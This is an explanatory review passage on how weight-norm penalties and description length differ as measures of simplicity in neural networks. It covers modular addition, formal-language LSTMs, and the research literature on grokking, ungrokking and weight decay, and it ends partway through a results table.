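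### Spreading the work over many connections

Suppose four inputs always carry the same number x, and a network has to output 4x. It can put a weight of 4 on one input and ignore the others, or put a weight of 1 on each. The single weight has a squared norm of 16 and takes 11 bits to encode. The four weights have a squared norm of 4 and take 28 bits, and a full description also has to list four connections instead of one. An L2 penalty is therefore lower for the network with the longer description. A penalty on the sum of absolute values (L1) is the same for both, since each sum is 4.

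Here the smaller norm reduces the effect of input noise. If each input has independent noise with variance v, the output noise has variance v times the squared norm, which is 16v for the single weight and 4v for the four weights.

The extra length arises because the code lists connections one at a time. A program can describe any number of equal weights in one line, as with the earlier thousand copies of 0.01, so the difference almost disappears in Kolmogorov complexity.

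### One frequency or all of them

A less artificial case is modular addition, where a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit computes (u_a + v_b)² and adds w_c times the result to the score of each possible answer c.

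They prove that if the training set contains every pair of numbers and the network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, then in the network with the largest margin, each unit's weights trace a cosine wave around the p numbers. They also prove that the units together use every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2, which is 35 frequencies for p = 71.

One frequency would be enough to get every answer right. A group of units with frequency k can give answer c a score proportional to

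cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is largest only at the correct c. But for p = 71 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.996, a margin of about 0.004. If the network averages all 35 frequencies, the correct answer still scores 1, while the waves cancel at every wrong answer and leave −1/70. The margin is then 1.014, about 260 times larger.

The theorem uses the L2,3 norm instead of plain L2. This norm is computed by taking the Euclidean length of each unit's weights, adding up the cubes of these lengths and taking the cube root. Doubling all the weights of a squaring unit multiplies its output by eight, so replacing one unit with several smaller copies that have the same total output leaves this norm unchanged. (Plain L2 has the same property in two-layer ReLU networks, as in the earlier example with c = 6.) The gain therefore comes from the cancellation between frequencies,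 not from splitting units.

Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that works as a lookup table, with two hidden units for every pair (a, b). It could store any function of two such numbers, and it shows no frequency pattern. The table below compares it with the wave networks for p = 71. The norms can be calculated directly from the constructions once each unit's weights are balanced.

| Network | Hidden units | L2,3 norm for a margin of 1 | L2 norm for a margin of 1 |
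|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 8 | 82.5 | 117 |
| Lookup table | 10,082 | 23.6 | 110 |
| All frequencies | 280 | 12.9 | 33 |

The network with all frequencies has the smallest norm on both measures. The lookup table has a smaller norm than the eight-unit network, clearly in L2,3 and narrowly in L2, even though it has more than a thousand times as many units.

The choice of L2,3 does not seem to cause the spread. When Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units and a plain L2 penalty, its units were also spread almost evenly over the frequencies. The units were slightly less pure, with about 90% of a typical unit's power in its main frequency. Networks that solve other group operations, such as composing rearrangements of five objects, behave similarly, although for some groups the largest-margin network uses only some of the available patterns.

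All three networks in the table give the same answers, so K(f) is the same for each if f is the function from a pair of numbers to its answer. The norm conflicts instead with the length of a list of units. A short program could generate all 280 units from one formula, and it would hardly be longer than a program that generates eight. In some of these tasks, the norm and description length agree. For the parity of k bits out of n, Morwani and colleagues prove that the largest-margin network ignores the irrelevant bits and gives all the relevant ones weights of the same size, a pattern that also has a short description.

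### Large weights with few digits

Some simple computations need large weights. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a few numbers in memory. At each step it multiplies each stored number by a "forget gate", whose value is

σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)),

and then adds something new. A network that counts has to keep its count intact, so the gate should equal 1, but σ(w) only approaches 1 as w grows. At w = 5 the gate is 0.9933, and a stored number loses almost half its value in 100 steps. At w = 127 the loss per step is around 10⁻⁵⁵, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register.

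Increasing a weight from 5 to 127 multiplies its square by 645 but adds only 8 bits to the description. The steep spike and the step function discussed earlier are similar cases.

### Small weights with many digits

A smaller weight can also have a longer description. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The first is 1/10 and the second is 1,117/50,000, so the second has a much longer description, although its square is about 20 times smaller.

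Lan and colleagues give a more extreme case, which encodes a string of bits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ as the number

(2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2bₙ + 1)/4ⁿ.

This number is always below 1. The string 101 becomes 55/64, and a string of a thousand bits becomes a fraction whose numerator and denominator each have about two thousand binary digits. That fraction still adds less than 1 to the squared norm.

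| Weight | Squared | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 55/64 | 0.74 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.02234 | 0.0005 | 57 |

Lan and colleagues concede that gradient training would most probably not reach weights as finely tuned as the thousand-bit example. They worry about milder memorisation, in which slightly adjusted weights match accidents of the training sample. Computer formats also limit how much a single weight can store to, for example, 16 bits in a 16-bit format, though a large network has billions of weights.

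### A network that counts exactly

Lan and colleagues used one formal language, aⁿbⁿ, to test whether these differences matter. Its strings have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network predicts the next symbol at each position, and it has to count to do this correctly for every n.

They built an LSTM by hand that solves the task exactly, and called it the golden network. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalty and other precautions against overfitting. The longest training string had n = 21. The trained network with the lowest loss on held-out strings handled every string up to n = 72. At n = 73, its count had drifted enough that it began to accept strings with one b missing.

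The golden network sets its gates with weights of 127 and 254, which contribute about 403,000 to its squared norm. To compare objectives, Lan and colleagues measured the loss at points on a plane through each network, spanned by two random directions in weight space. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the lowest loss was about 37,200 near the golden network and 42 near the best trained one. Replacing the penalty with description length reversed the order, giving about 3,920 near the golden network and 5,880 near the trained one.

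The best network trained without a penalty or early stopping fits the training strings slightly better than the golden network, with a loss of 0.357 against 0.358, and its squared norm is hundreds of times smaller. An L2 penalty of any strength therefore ranks it above the golden network, although the golden network does better on long strings.

The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of 127. With 20 instead, the count would drift by less than 0.005 on the longest test strings (n = 1,500), and the gates would contribute only 10,000 to the squared norm. That is still more than twenty times the squared norm of about 420 near the best trained network.

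The evidence that description length picks out the golden network is weaker than it looks. On the plane through that network, the golden network had the best score under description length, whereas the best point under L2 was a neighbour with 99.87% test accuracy. But a random step away from the golden network replaces simple numbers with ones that take more bits to encode. Changing 127 to 127.3 raises its encoded length from 19 to 33 bits, and the many zero weights become long fractions. Almost any network with whole-number weights would probably look like a minimum on such a plane, including one that counts wrongly. The comparison between the golden and the trained network is less affected by this problem, but it also benefits from a person having chosen the golden weights. Lan and colleagues picked 127 instead of 128 because it takes fewer bits in their code.

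### Six languages under three kinds of training

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages:

- aⁿbⁿ, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which adds an equal number of c's
- Dyck-1, strings of correctly matched parentheses, and Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket
- Arithmetic, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1)
- Toy-English, sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

Dyck-1 and aⁿbⁿ need one counter, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ needs two. Dyck-2 and Arithmetic need a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first.

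For each language they started from a golden network, whose predicted probabilities match the true ones, to test whether each objective would keep a correct solution, not whether it could find one. The networks are small recurrent graphs of units and connections. The code covers both this structure and the weights, which it writes as fractions as described above.

The first experiment used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the best penalised score. The algorithm could add or remove units and connections as well as change weights. The initial population included one golden network. The table compares the golden network with the network the search selected under an L2 penalty. The test gap is the percentage by which the loss on test strings exceeds the theoretical minimum.

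| Language | Squared norm: golden / L2 | Code length in bits: golden / L2 | Test gap with L2 | Test gap with description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 15.0 / 2.9 | 139 / 600 | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 16.4 / 3.3 | 241 / 602 | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Dyck-1 | 15.0 / 24.7 | 113 / 1,140 | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 35.1 / 36.0 | 579 / 2,248 | 21.3% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic | 54.7 / 15.9 | 967 / 1,200 | 1.4% | −0.4% |
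| Toy-English | 61.0 / 8.2 | 870 / 1,330 | 21.0% | 2.0% |

In four of the languages, the L2 search selected a network with a much smaller norm and a longer code than the golden one. In the two Dyck languages, the selected network had a longer code and also a slightly or clearly larger norm. On Dyck-1, it saved 65 bits on the training data, but its squared norm was 9.7 larger and its code 1,027 bits longer. Description length therefore favours the golden network, while an L2 penalty on the same summed loss favours the selected one for any λ below about 6.7. The penalty used on Dyck-1 was too weak to offset the gain from memorisation, and a stronger one would have ranked the golden network higher.

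All six L2 networks gave probability zero to some correct symbol in the test strings, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, so each such symbol has a loss of about 33 bits. A different replacement would have given different percentage gaps. The code lengths are not independent evidence, because only one of the objectives penalized long codes.

The comparison is also somewhat circular for four of the languages. Their golden networks came from earlier searches that minimised description length, so it is unsurprising that the same objective keeps them. Arithmetic and Toy-English are fairer tests because people built their golden networks by hand. Minimising description length cut both networks to less than half their code length and left gaps of −0.4% and 2.0%. (A gap can be negative because the test set is finite.) The L2 gaps were 1.4% and 21.0%,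 so description length did slightly better on Arithmetic and much better on Toy-English.

The second experiment kept the structure fixed and let the genetic algorithm change only weights and biases. This removed much of the difference for the languages that need only counters. The L2 gap was 0.1% on aⁿbⁿ, 0.0% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ and 1.2% on Dyck-1, compared with 0.1% or less for description length on each. On aⁿbⁿ, the L2 search reduced the squared norm from 15.0 to 4.4 and nearly doubled the code length, yet the network performed as well as before. Most of the damage in the first experiment had come from the freedom to add units. But on Dyck-2 and Toy-English, the L2 gaps were still 11.2% and 39.3%, compared with 0.0% and 0.8% for description length.

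### Gradient descent from a correct solution

The third experiment is closest to ordinary training. Abudy and colleagues started at golden weights and trained with Adam for 1,000 passes through the data, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or none. They could do this for only three languages, because the other golden networks contain steps that have no useful gradient. On Dyck-1, the test gap rose from 0.8% to 1.0% with no penalty and to 4.4% with L2. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, it rose from zero to 0.1% with no penalty and to 2.1% with L2. On aⁿbⁿ, all the gaps stayed below 1%.

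After gradient descent on Dyck-1, the L2 penalty did harm by shrinking weights that the solution needed to be large, not through memorisation. The L2 network fitted the training data 1.2% worse than the true grammar does, whereas in the genetic search it fitted the data 4.2% better.

Code length explains little in this experiment. On Dyck-1 it rose from 148 bits to 4,874 with the L2 penalty and to 4,876 without it. The code favours simple fractions, and any small change to a weight turns a simple fraction into one that takes more bits to write. Code length therefore rises whenever the network is trained, and hardly differs between one kind of training and another. A code that rounded each weight as coarsely as the predictions allow, as Hinton and van Camp proposed, might give a different result.

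Abudy and colleagues correctly conclude that the golden solutions are not even local minima of the penalised objectives, but this holds for nearly any exact solution to any task. The loss has zero gradient at its minimum, while the penalty still pulls every non-zero weight towards zero. The experiment does not show how far the weights would move before the rising loss stopped them, which is what matters. It used one penalty strength, λ = 1, and one random seed. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam can move a weight by roughly 0.1 in 1,000 steps. On all three languages, the squared norm fell by about as much as it would if each weight had moved that far towards zero. This suggests that the penalty was dominating and that the runs ended while the weights were still moving. A weaker penalty might have raised the loss by much less than 4.4%, and a longer run at λ = 1 might have raised it by far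 more.

This experiment did not use gradient descent to train any network on description length, because the fraction code has no gradient. The evidence for description length's advantage over L2 therefore comes from genetic search that started with a correct solution in the population. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, gradient descent on a description-length objective did not find the short solution, but they used a different architecture and code, so their result does not directly test Abudy and colleagues' claim.

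### Why this does not contradict the equivalence on a fixed grid

The cases above are compatible with Musat's theorem, which relates the smallest weight norm of a network that can compute a function to the function's Kolmogorov complexity. This is partly because the theorem uses a fixed grid and looped networks, which rule out some of these cases.

Restricting weights to a grid prevents a small weight from hiding information in extra digits. If weights must be multiples of 0.001 between −1 and 1, there are 2,001 possible values, so each weight can store at most 11 bits. Abudy and colleagues' search had no such limit, so a small weight could have as many digits as were useful.

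Musat's networks don't need large weights because they can switch exactly. Their attention selects the position with the highest score, however small its lead, and a ReLU unit returns exactly zero for any negative input. He shows that such a network can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, using only the weights −1, 0 and 1. This includes a machine that checks aⁿbⁿ for every n. The golden LSTM uses weights of 127 because its gates only approach 0 and 1.

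Spreading a weight over several smaller ones can still lower the squared norm when weights are restricted to a grid. With a grid spacing of 1, four weights of 1 have a squared norm of 4, while one weight of 4 has a squared norm of 16. But the theorem compares the best network for a function with the shortest program for it. It does not imply that both measures rank any two networks for the same function in the same order. The measures can therefore rank the one-frequency and all-frequency networks for modular addition differently without contradicting the theorem.

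The equivalence also does not cover functions as simple as these. The golden networks have codes of 113 to 967 bits, but the matrix in which Musat stores a program has enough room only for programs longer than about 65,500 bits. For a 1,000-bit program, his formula gives an 11 × 11 matrix, whose 121 entries cannot hold the program. Other constructions could handle shorter programs, but the fixed part of the network that reads and runs them would then account for much of the norm.

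Ordinary language models meet only some of the theorem's conditions. Their softmax attention approaches an exact choice only as the differences between scores grow, and with a fixed number of layers, small weights can increase those differences only so far. In these models, a rule that is short to state but requires exact switching can still need a large norm.

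## How does weight decay produce grokking?

In grokking, a network first fits its training data with a solution that fails on new examples, then, much later in the same training run, moves to one that works on them. Weight decay seems to drive this change in the best-understood cases, and researchers know a good deal about both solutions.

### A network that generalises late

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered the effect in small transformers that fill in tables. Each table gives the result of an operation, such as division modulo 97, for every pair of symbols. The network trains on part of the table and predicts the rest. The symbols carry no information about the numbers they stand for, so the network can learn about them only from the equations they appear in.

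In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. Its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. When the task was to compose rearrangements of five objects and the training set covered 25–30% of the table, cutting the data by a further 1% raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%.

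On the same task, Power and colleagues compared several ways of training with a budget of 100,000 steps. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most other changes. Decay towards the starting weights instead of towards zero also helped, but less. They concluded that closeness to zero explains part of the benefit, though not all of it. (The best-known run used no weight decay, so decay cannot be the whole explanation.)

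### The algorithm inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used AdamW on the whole training set at every step, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The network fitted the training pairs quickly, but reached nearly 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 steps. At these settings, decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of e every 1,000 steps, so generalisation took about ten times as long as that.

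The trained network turns addition into rotation around a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The computation then has four steps:

1. The embedding layer converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into the matching sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).
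4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The waves partly cancel at wrong answers, as in Morwani and colleagues' largest-margin networks. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the margin is more than 300 times larger than with one frequency. Morwani and colleagues' networks use every frequency, but their theorem covers a different architecture, so we cannot infer from it whether five frequencies are the best choice for this transformer.

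The evidence for the algorithm is strong. The matrix that maps the 512 hidden units to the scores has a rank of about 10, with one direction for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions in the hidden units' output, the loss halved. When they removed these directions instead, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing.

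They also tracked the algorithm during training by measuring the loss with only the five key frequencies kept in the output, and the training loss with those frequencies removed. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 steps without using the key frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly and the sum of squared weights fell, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. From step 9,400 to about step 14,000, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, the network lost what it had memorised, and the test loss dropped. The new solution therefore began forming long before test accuracy improved.

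### Two circuits that compete for norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why the network switches from one solution to the other in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They suppose that the network contains two circuits that both give the right answers on the training data. The memorising circuit works only on those examples, while the generalising circuit also works on unseen ones.

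Once the network gets every training answer correct, larger scores for those answers still lower the cross-entropy loss. Larger scores require larger weights, however, and weight decay shrinks the weights. At a minimum of the penalised loss, these two effects balance for each circuit. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same score with a smaller weight norm, so shifting some of the score to the more efficient circuit lowers the penalty without raising the cross-entropy loss.

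Grokking requires the generalising circuit to be more efficient than the memorising one and slower to learn. Training therefore fits the data with the memorising circuit first. The loss is then tiny, but the sum of loss and penalty can still fall if the generalising circuit grows and the memorising one shrinks.

Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by a strength that gradient descent could adjust. The memorising table needed twice the norm for the same score, but its strength grew faster at first. The simulation showed the usual delay before the test loss fell. It never fell when they made the generalising table the less efficient one, and it fell straight away when both tables learned at the same speed.

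The simulation assumes that a circuit of strength s has squared norm s^(2/κ) × P², where P is its norm at strength 1. In a plain ReLU network without biases, κ is the number of layers. The simulation used κ = 1.2. At that value, the total squared norm needed for a given total score is smallest when the generalising circuit produces 8/9 of the score and the memorising circuit produces 1/9. If κ is 2 or more, it is smallest when the circuit with the smaller P produces the whole score.

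On a new input, the memorising table gives its score to a wrong answer, so the combined answer is correct only when the generalising table's score is larger. A gradual shift in the tables' relative strength can therefore cause a sudden jump in accuracy, which fits what Nanda and colleagues saw.

The theory assumes slow learning without explaining it, and the cause may differ from task to task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules. Varma and colleagues attribute the delay in those experiments to very large starting weights. A network with such weights memorises quickly, and regularisation then takes a long time to reduce the norm to the range where the network generalises. Varma and colleagues expect the delay in modular addition to have a different cause.

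In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) propose a cause of grokking in transformers, based on a simplified model with one attention head. To generalise, the head has to attend to every token that matters for the answer. But the gradient that would shift its attention to those tokens is at most proportional to the square root of the loss, so when memorisation cuts the loss by a factor of 10,000, the limit on that gradient falls by a factor of 100. Weight decay must first erode the memorised solution, which takes time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. They also argue that a moderate weight norm is not enough for generalisation if the head attends to the wrong tokens. Their proof that a moderate norm and correct attention together are enough assumes that the later layers find a good solution once attention is correct.

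### Why the amount of data decides which circuit wins

Whether the generalising circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. Varma and colleagues consider adding one example to the training set. If the network already predicts it correctly, the weights can stay the same. Otherwise they have to change to fit it, which on average increases their norm. A memorising circuit has to change for almost every new example, but a circuit that computes modular addition never does, so the norm it needs for a given score doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

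With only a handful of examples, memorising should take less norm than building a circuit that uses sines and cosines to generalise. As examples are added, the two circuits should become equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Weight decay favours the memorising circuit below that size and the generalising circuit above it. If a task has few possible inputs, even the complete set may be smaller than the critical size.

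The critical size should not depend on how strong the decay is, since it comes from comparing the norms of the two circuits. Stronger decay may speed up the transition, but it should not change which circuit it favors.

### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers similar to Nanda and colleagues' network. They first measured how much norm each circuit needs. They trained networks on random answers to get ones that only memorise. They trained others on large datasets to get ones that only generalise, and kept those in which more than 95% of the output came from the expected waves. They varied the dataset size, the decay strength and the random starting weights, then grouped the networks by their score for the correct answer.

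At a fixed score, the memorising networks' norm rose with the number of examples and the generalising networks' norm did not, as predicted. But the norms varied considerably with the starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Random answers may also overstate what memorising real sums requires, because a + b and b + a have the same answer in real sums, so a network can store them as one fact.

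In the second test, Varma and colleagues took networks that had already generalised and continued training them on fewer examples. Each network had trained on all 12,769 pairs and answered every one correctly. If the reduced set was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. It differs from the forgetting that often happens when networks train on new material, because the researchers only removed examples and the old solution still fitted the rest.

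Accuracy dropped sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different decay strengths almost coincided. Similar experiments on nine other tasks also produced ungrokking, usually with a threshold that did not depend on decay strength. These results are the best evidence for the theory. Below the threshold, weight decay favours memorisation even when training starts from a perfect general solution, and we would not expect this if weight decay simply improved generalisation.

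The threshold also shows that weight norm and description length can favour different solutions. In Python, the expression (a+b)%113 has nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits each. Storing an answer between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits, so the rule is shorter than a list of eleven answers. In the ungrokking runs, however, accuracy fell to about 70% at 800–1,000 pairs, and the networks went back to memorising on smaller sets. The smallest set had 390 pairs, whose answers take about 2,660 bits to list. A learner that favoured short Python programs would have kept the rule. The comparison depends on the language, and a code for network weights would put the crossover somewhere else, but the gap is large.

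In the third test, Varma and colleagues looked for networks stuck between the two solutions. Near the critical size the circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of them and reach only middling accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. They ran ten random starts at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of these 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one example levelled off at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. With 1,532 pairs, one run stayed near 55% for about ten million steps and then rose to 100%.

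*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, credits the theory with predicting both ungrokking and semi-grokking. The theory did predict ungrokking, but semi-grokking is weaker support for it, because the theory also allowed for one circuit to take over completely, and Varma and colleagues say that it does not determine which outcome occurs. In the simplified model, mixtures occur only when κ is below 2, but a transformer's output depends on more than two weight matrices in sequence. Varma and colleagues also suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training.

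The threshold also depends on the weights from which training starts. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, more than twice as many as the ungrokking runs needed. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". The norms of the available circuits determine which solution weight decay favours, but training has to find the circuits first. Varma and colleagues also expect less abrupt changes in realistic tasks, where many circuits contribute to performance and differ widely in speed and efficiency. Grokking is sudden in modular addition because there are no circuits with intermediate speed and efficiency.

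### Sliding along the solutions that fit

A later account describes the same process without mentioning circuits. The interpolating solutions of a large network usually form a continuous set, so the weights can move from one solution to another while the loss stays at zero. The loss has no gradient on this set, and just off it, gradient descent on the loss moves the weights almost straight back. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. The loss cancels the part of this pull at right angles to the set but not the part along it, so the weights move along the set in the direction that lowers the norm fastest.

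Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove this for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in the limit where the decay strength λ goes to zero. The weights follow

rate of change of w = −∇loss(w) − λw.

At first the weights move almost as they would without decay, and they settle where the loss has zero gradient. Weight decay then moves them slowly through other zero-gradient points toward a smaller norm. This drift becomes visible only after a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay. Halving λ therefore doubles the length of the slow phase, in line with Nanda and colleagues' finding that weaker decay delays grokking.

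The earlier example of two weights whose product must be 6 illustrates the slide. Suppose a model outputs abx, and training first reaches a = 6 and b = 1, where the squared norm is 37. The loss gradient does not change a² − b², but weight decay shrinks it exponentially, from 35 to about 4.7 after a time of 1/λ. The weights are then about 2.97 and 2.02, and their squared norm is 12.9, close to the minimum of 12.

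The squared norm has fallen by two thirds, but the model computes 6x throughout, so its predictions on new inputs haven't changed. The slide can improve those predictions only if it also changes the function. Musat's addition model, described earlier with three weights, has a two-weight version that learns from 1 + 1 = 2 alone. Starting from weights of (−1, 1), it first fits the example at about (0, 2), where it would return 0 for 1 + 0. The slide then takes the weights to (1, 1), where the model adds correctly. Boursier and colleagues stress that their theorem is about optimisation and does not by itself imply any improvement on new data.

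The proofs also require conditions that the main grokking experiments do not meet. Boursier and colleagues assume a smooth loss and weights that stay bounded when training without decay. The bound excludes classification of separable data, where the weights grow without limit. They also assume that the solutions near the end of the fast phase form a smooth set of local minima, and that the loss curves upward by more than some minimum amount in every direction away from that set. Musat assumes squared error, a smooth network with at least as many weights as output values to fit, infinitely small steps, perfect memorisation and weight decay approaching zero. Nanda's and Varma's groups trained ReLU networks with cross-entropy and AdamW at a weight decay of 1, so the geometric account is an analogy for those networks.

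Musat's experiments suggest that the analogy is reasonable. He trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition with squared error, and at each step compared the change in the weights with the direction that lowers the norm fastest without changing the fit. The two directions matched most closely when the networks began to generalise.

He then simulated a two-layer network for addition modulo 37. At every step, the simulation replaced the second layer with the smallest one that fitted the training data exactly, so the training loss was zero from the start, and adjusted the first layer to reduce the total norm. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for about 500 steps, then rose to 100% by about step 2,000, and the embeddings formed circles. In this setting, lowering the norm is enough to produce both the delay and the circular pattern. The simulation idealises training, since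 a real second layer does not adjust instantly.

The geometric account also explains why there is a critical dataset size. Each new example can only remove solutions from the set that fits the data, so the smallest norm in the set can only rise or stay the same. A solution that computes the true rule stays in the set at every dataset size, with the same norm. Once there is enough data that every memorising solution has a larger norm than this one, no memorising solution can have the smallest norm. When λ is small, its value affects how fast the weights slide towards lower norm, but not which solution has the smallest norm. Because the weights only move downhill from where they start, they can stop at a local minimum. This could explain why networks that start from random weights need more data than networks that have already learned the rule.

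How much the decline in norm improves predictions depends on whether the norm suits the task. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, study linear regression in which only a few of the true weights are non-zero. They find that the late improvement is larger when training minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values rather than the L2 norm, and when fewer true weights are non-zero. With noiseless data and far more weights than examples, they construct a family of norms in which a small change across a threshold can stop the solution from recovering the true weights. The solution then still fits the training data exactly, but predicts no better than a model with all its weights at zero.

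## Is a falling norm the cause of grokking?

The sum of squared weights fell sharply as Nanda and colleagues' network began to generalise. That could mean that grokking requires the norm to fall, that the norm determines how long grokking takes, or that training ends at a solution that generalises because it needs a smaller norm than memorising does. An experiment can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

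### Grokking while the norm rises

Power and colleagues' best-known run used no weight decay, and Kumar and colleagues (2023) also produced grokking with plain gradient descent, in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes Kumar and colleagues' explanation. In "lazy" training, a network's internal features stay almost fixed, and the network fits the data by changing how it combines them. It generalises later, once training starts to change the features. Multiplying the network's outputs by a large constant slows this change, and is mathematically equivalent to starting with large weights. Chou and colleagues correct this account by showing that, on several grokking tasks, the features had already been improving gradually before test accuracy rose.

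Golechha (2024) reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews in networks trained without weight decay, even as the weight norm rose, as Truong, Doan and colleagues recount in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). Golechha concluded that the norm merely correlates with grokking.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also found generalisation with a rising norm, in modular arithmetic with the help of a teacher network. They first trained the teacher, a one-layer transformer, to add or subtract modulo 113 until it generalised. They then used distillation to train a second network on the same operation modulo 107, partly from the correct answers and partly from the teacher's output probabilities. The second network generalised under Adam without weight decay while its norm rose continuously. Distillation produced generalisation even with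 20% of the table, where networks without a teacher failed to generalise in 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

These results show that a network can generalise without a falling norm, but the teacher supplied information about the general rule that ordinary training does not provide. When Singh and colleagues removed the teacher and used 30% of the table, the network grokked with AdamW and a decay of 1 but not with Adam and no decay. That comparison stopped at 15,000 iterations, whereas Power and colleagues' run without decay needed about a million steps. The failures at 20% are also less conclusive than Singh and colleagues suggest. A fifth of the table is about 2,290 pairs, and one of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from only 1,532 pairs, after about ten million steps.

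### Penalties on something other than the L2 norm

Notsawo and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs as training data. They penalised the L2 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or the nuclear norm. All three penalties produced grokking, and weaker penalties delayed generalisation longer. With the L1 penalty, the network generalised even though its L2 norm rose.

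A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the true rule is to return the first number, and the only training example has input (2, 1) and target 2. Gradient descent from zero stops at the weights (0.8, 0.4), which fit the example but return 0.8 instead of 1 for the input (1, 0). A small L1 penalty then moves the weights along the line of exact fits to (1, 0), which is the true rule. The sum of absolute values falls from 1.2 to 1, but the L2 norm rises from 0.89 to 1, so weight decay would have kept the model near the wrong solution.

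Notsawo and colleagues prove a general version of the two-phase process. If the loss is well behaved near the starting weights and the penalty is weak enough, training first fits the data. The penalised quantity then approaches the lowest value that any exact fit allows, after a further time proportional to

1/(learning rate × penalty strength).

This is the decay timescale for an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent. One experiment involved recovering a list of 100 weights, only five non-zero, from 30 measurements. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an L1 penalty strength of 0.00001, the penalty pulled each weight toward zero by a millionth per step. At that rate, moving a weight by 0.1 takes about 100,000 steps.

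With an L2 penalty in place of the L1 penalty and large initial weights, the error on new data still fell abruptly as the norm fell, but it levelled off well above zero. A falling L2 norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. It can even cause a sudden improvement that looks like grokking in a model that never learns the rule.

### Does grokking happen at a particular norm?

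*Omnigrok* explained grokking by proposing that networks generalise when their weight norm is within a certain range. Chou and colleagues doubt one of its examples, which uses handwritten digits. In that example, the starting weights are multiplied by more than four, and the network is trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Before test accuracy rose, the network's features got worse, as measured by the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on them. Under standard training, both this decline and the delay in test accuracy disappeared. The large starting norm therefore seems to have damaged the features in this example, rather than only delaying their improvement.

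*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) gives better evidence that weight decay affects the timing of grokking. Manir and Rupa trained networks to add modulo 97 on 20% of the pairs, and varied depth, architecture, activation function and decay. The table shows their results for four-layer feedforward networks trained with SGD for up to 400,000 steps. The delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalising.

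| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay in steps | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
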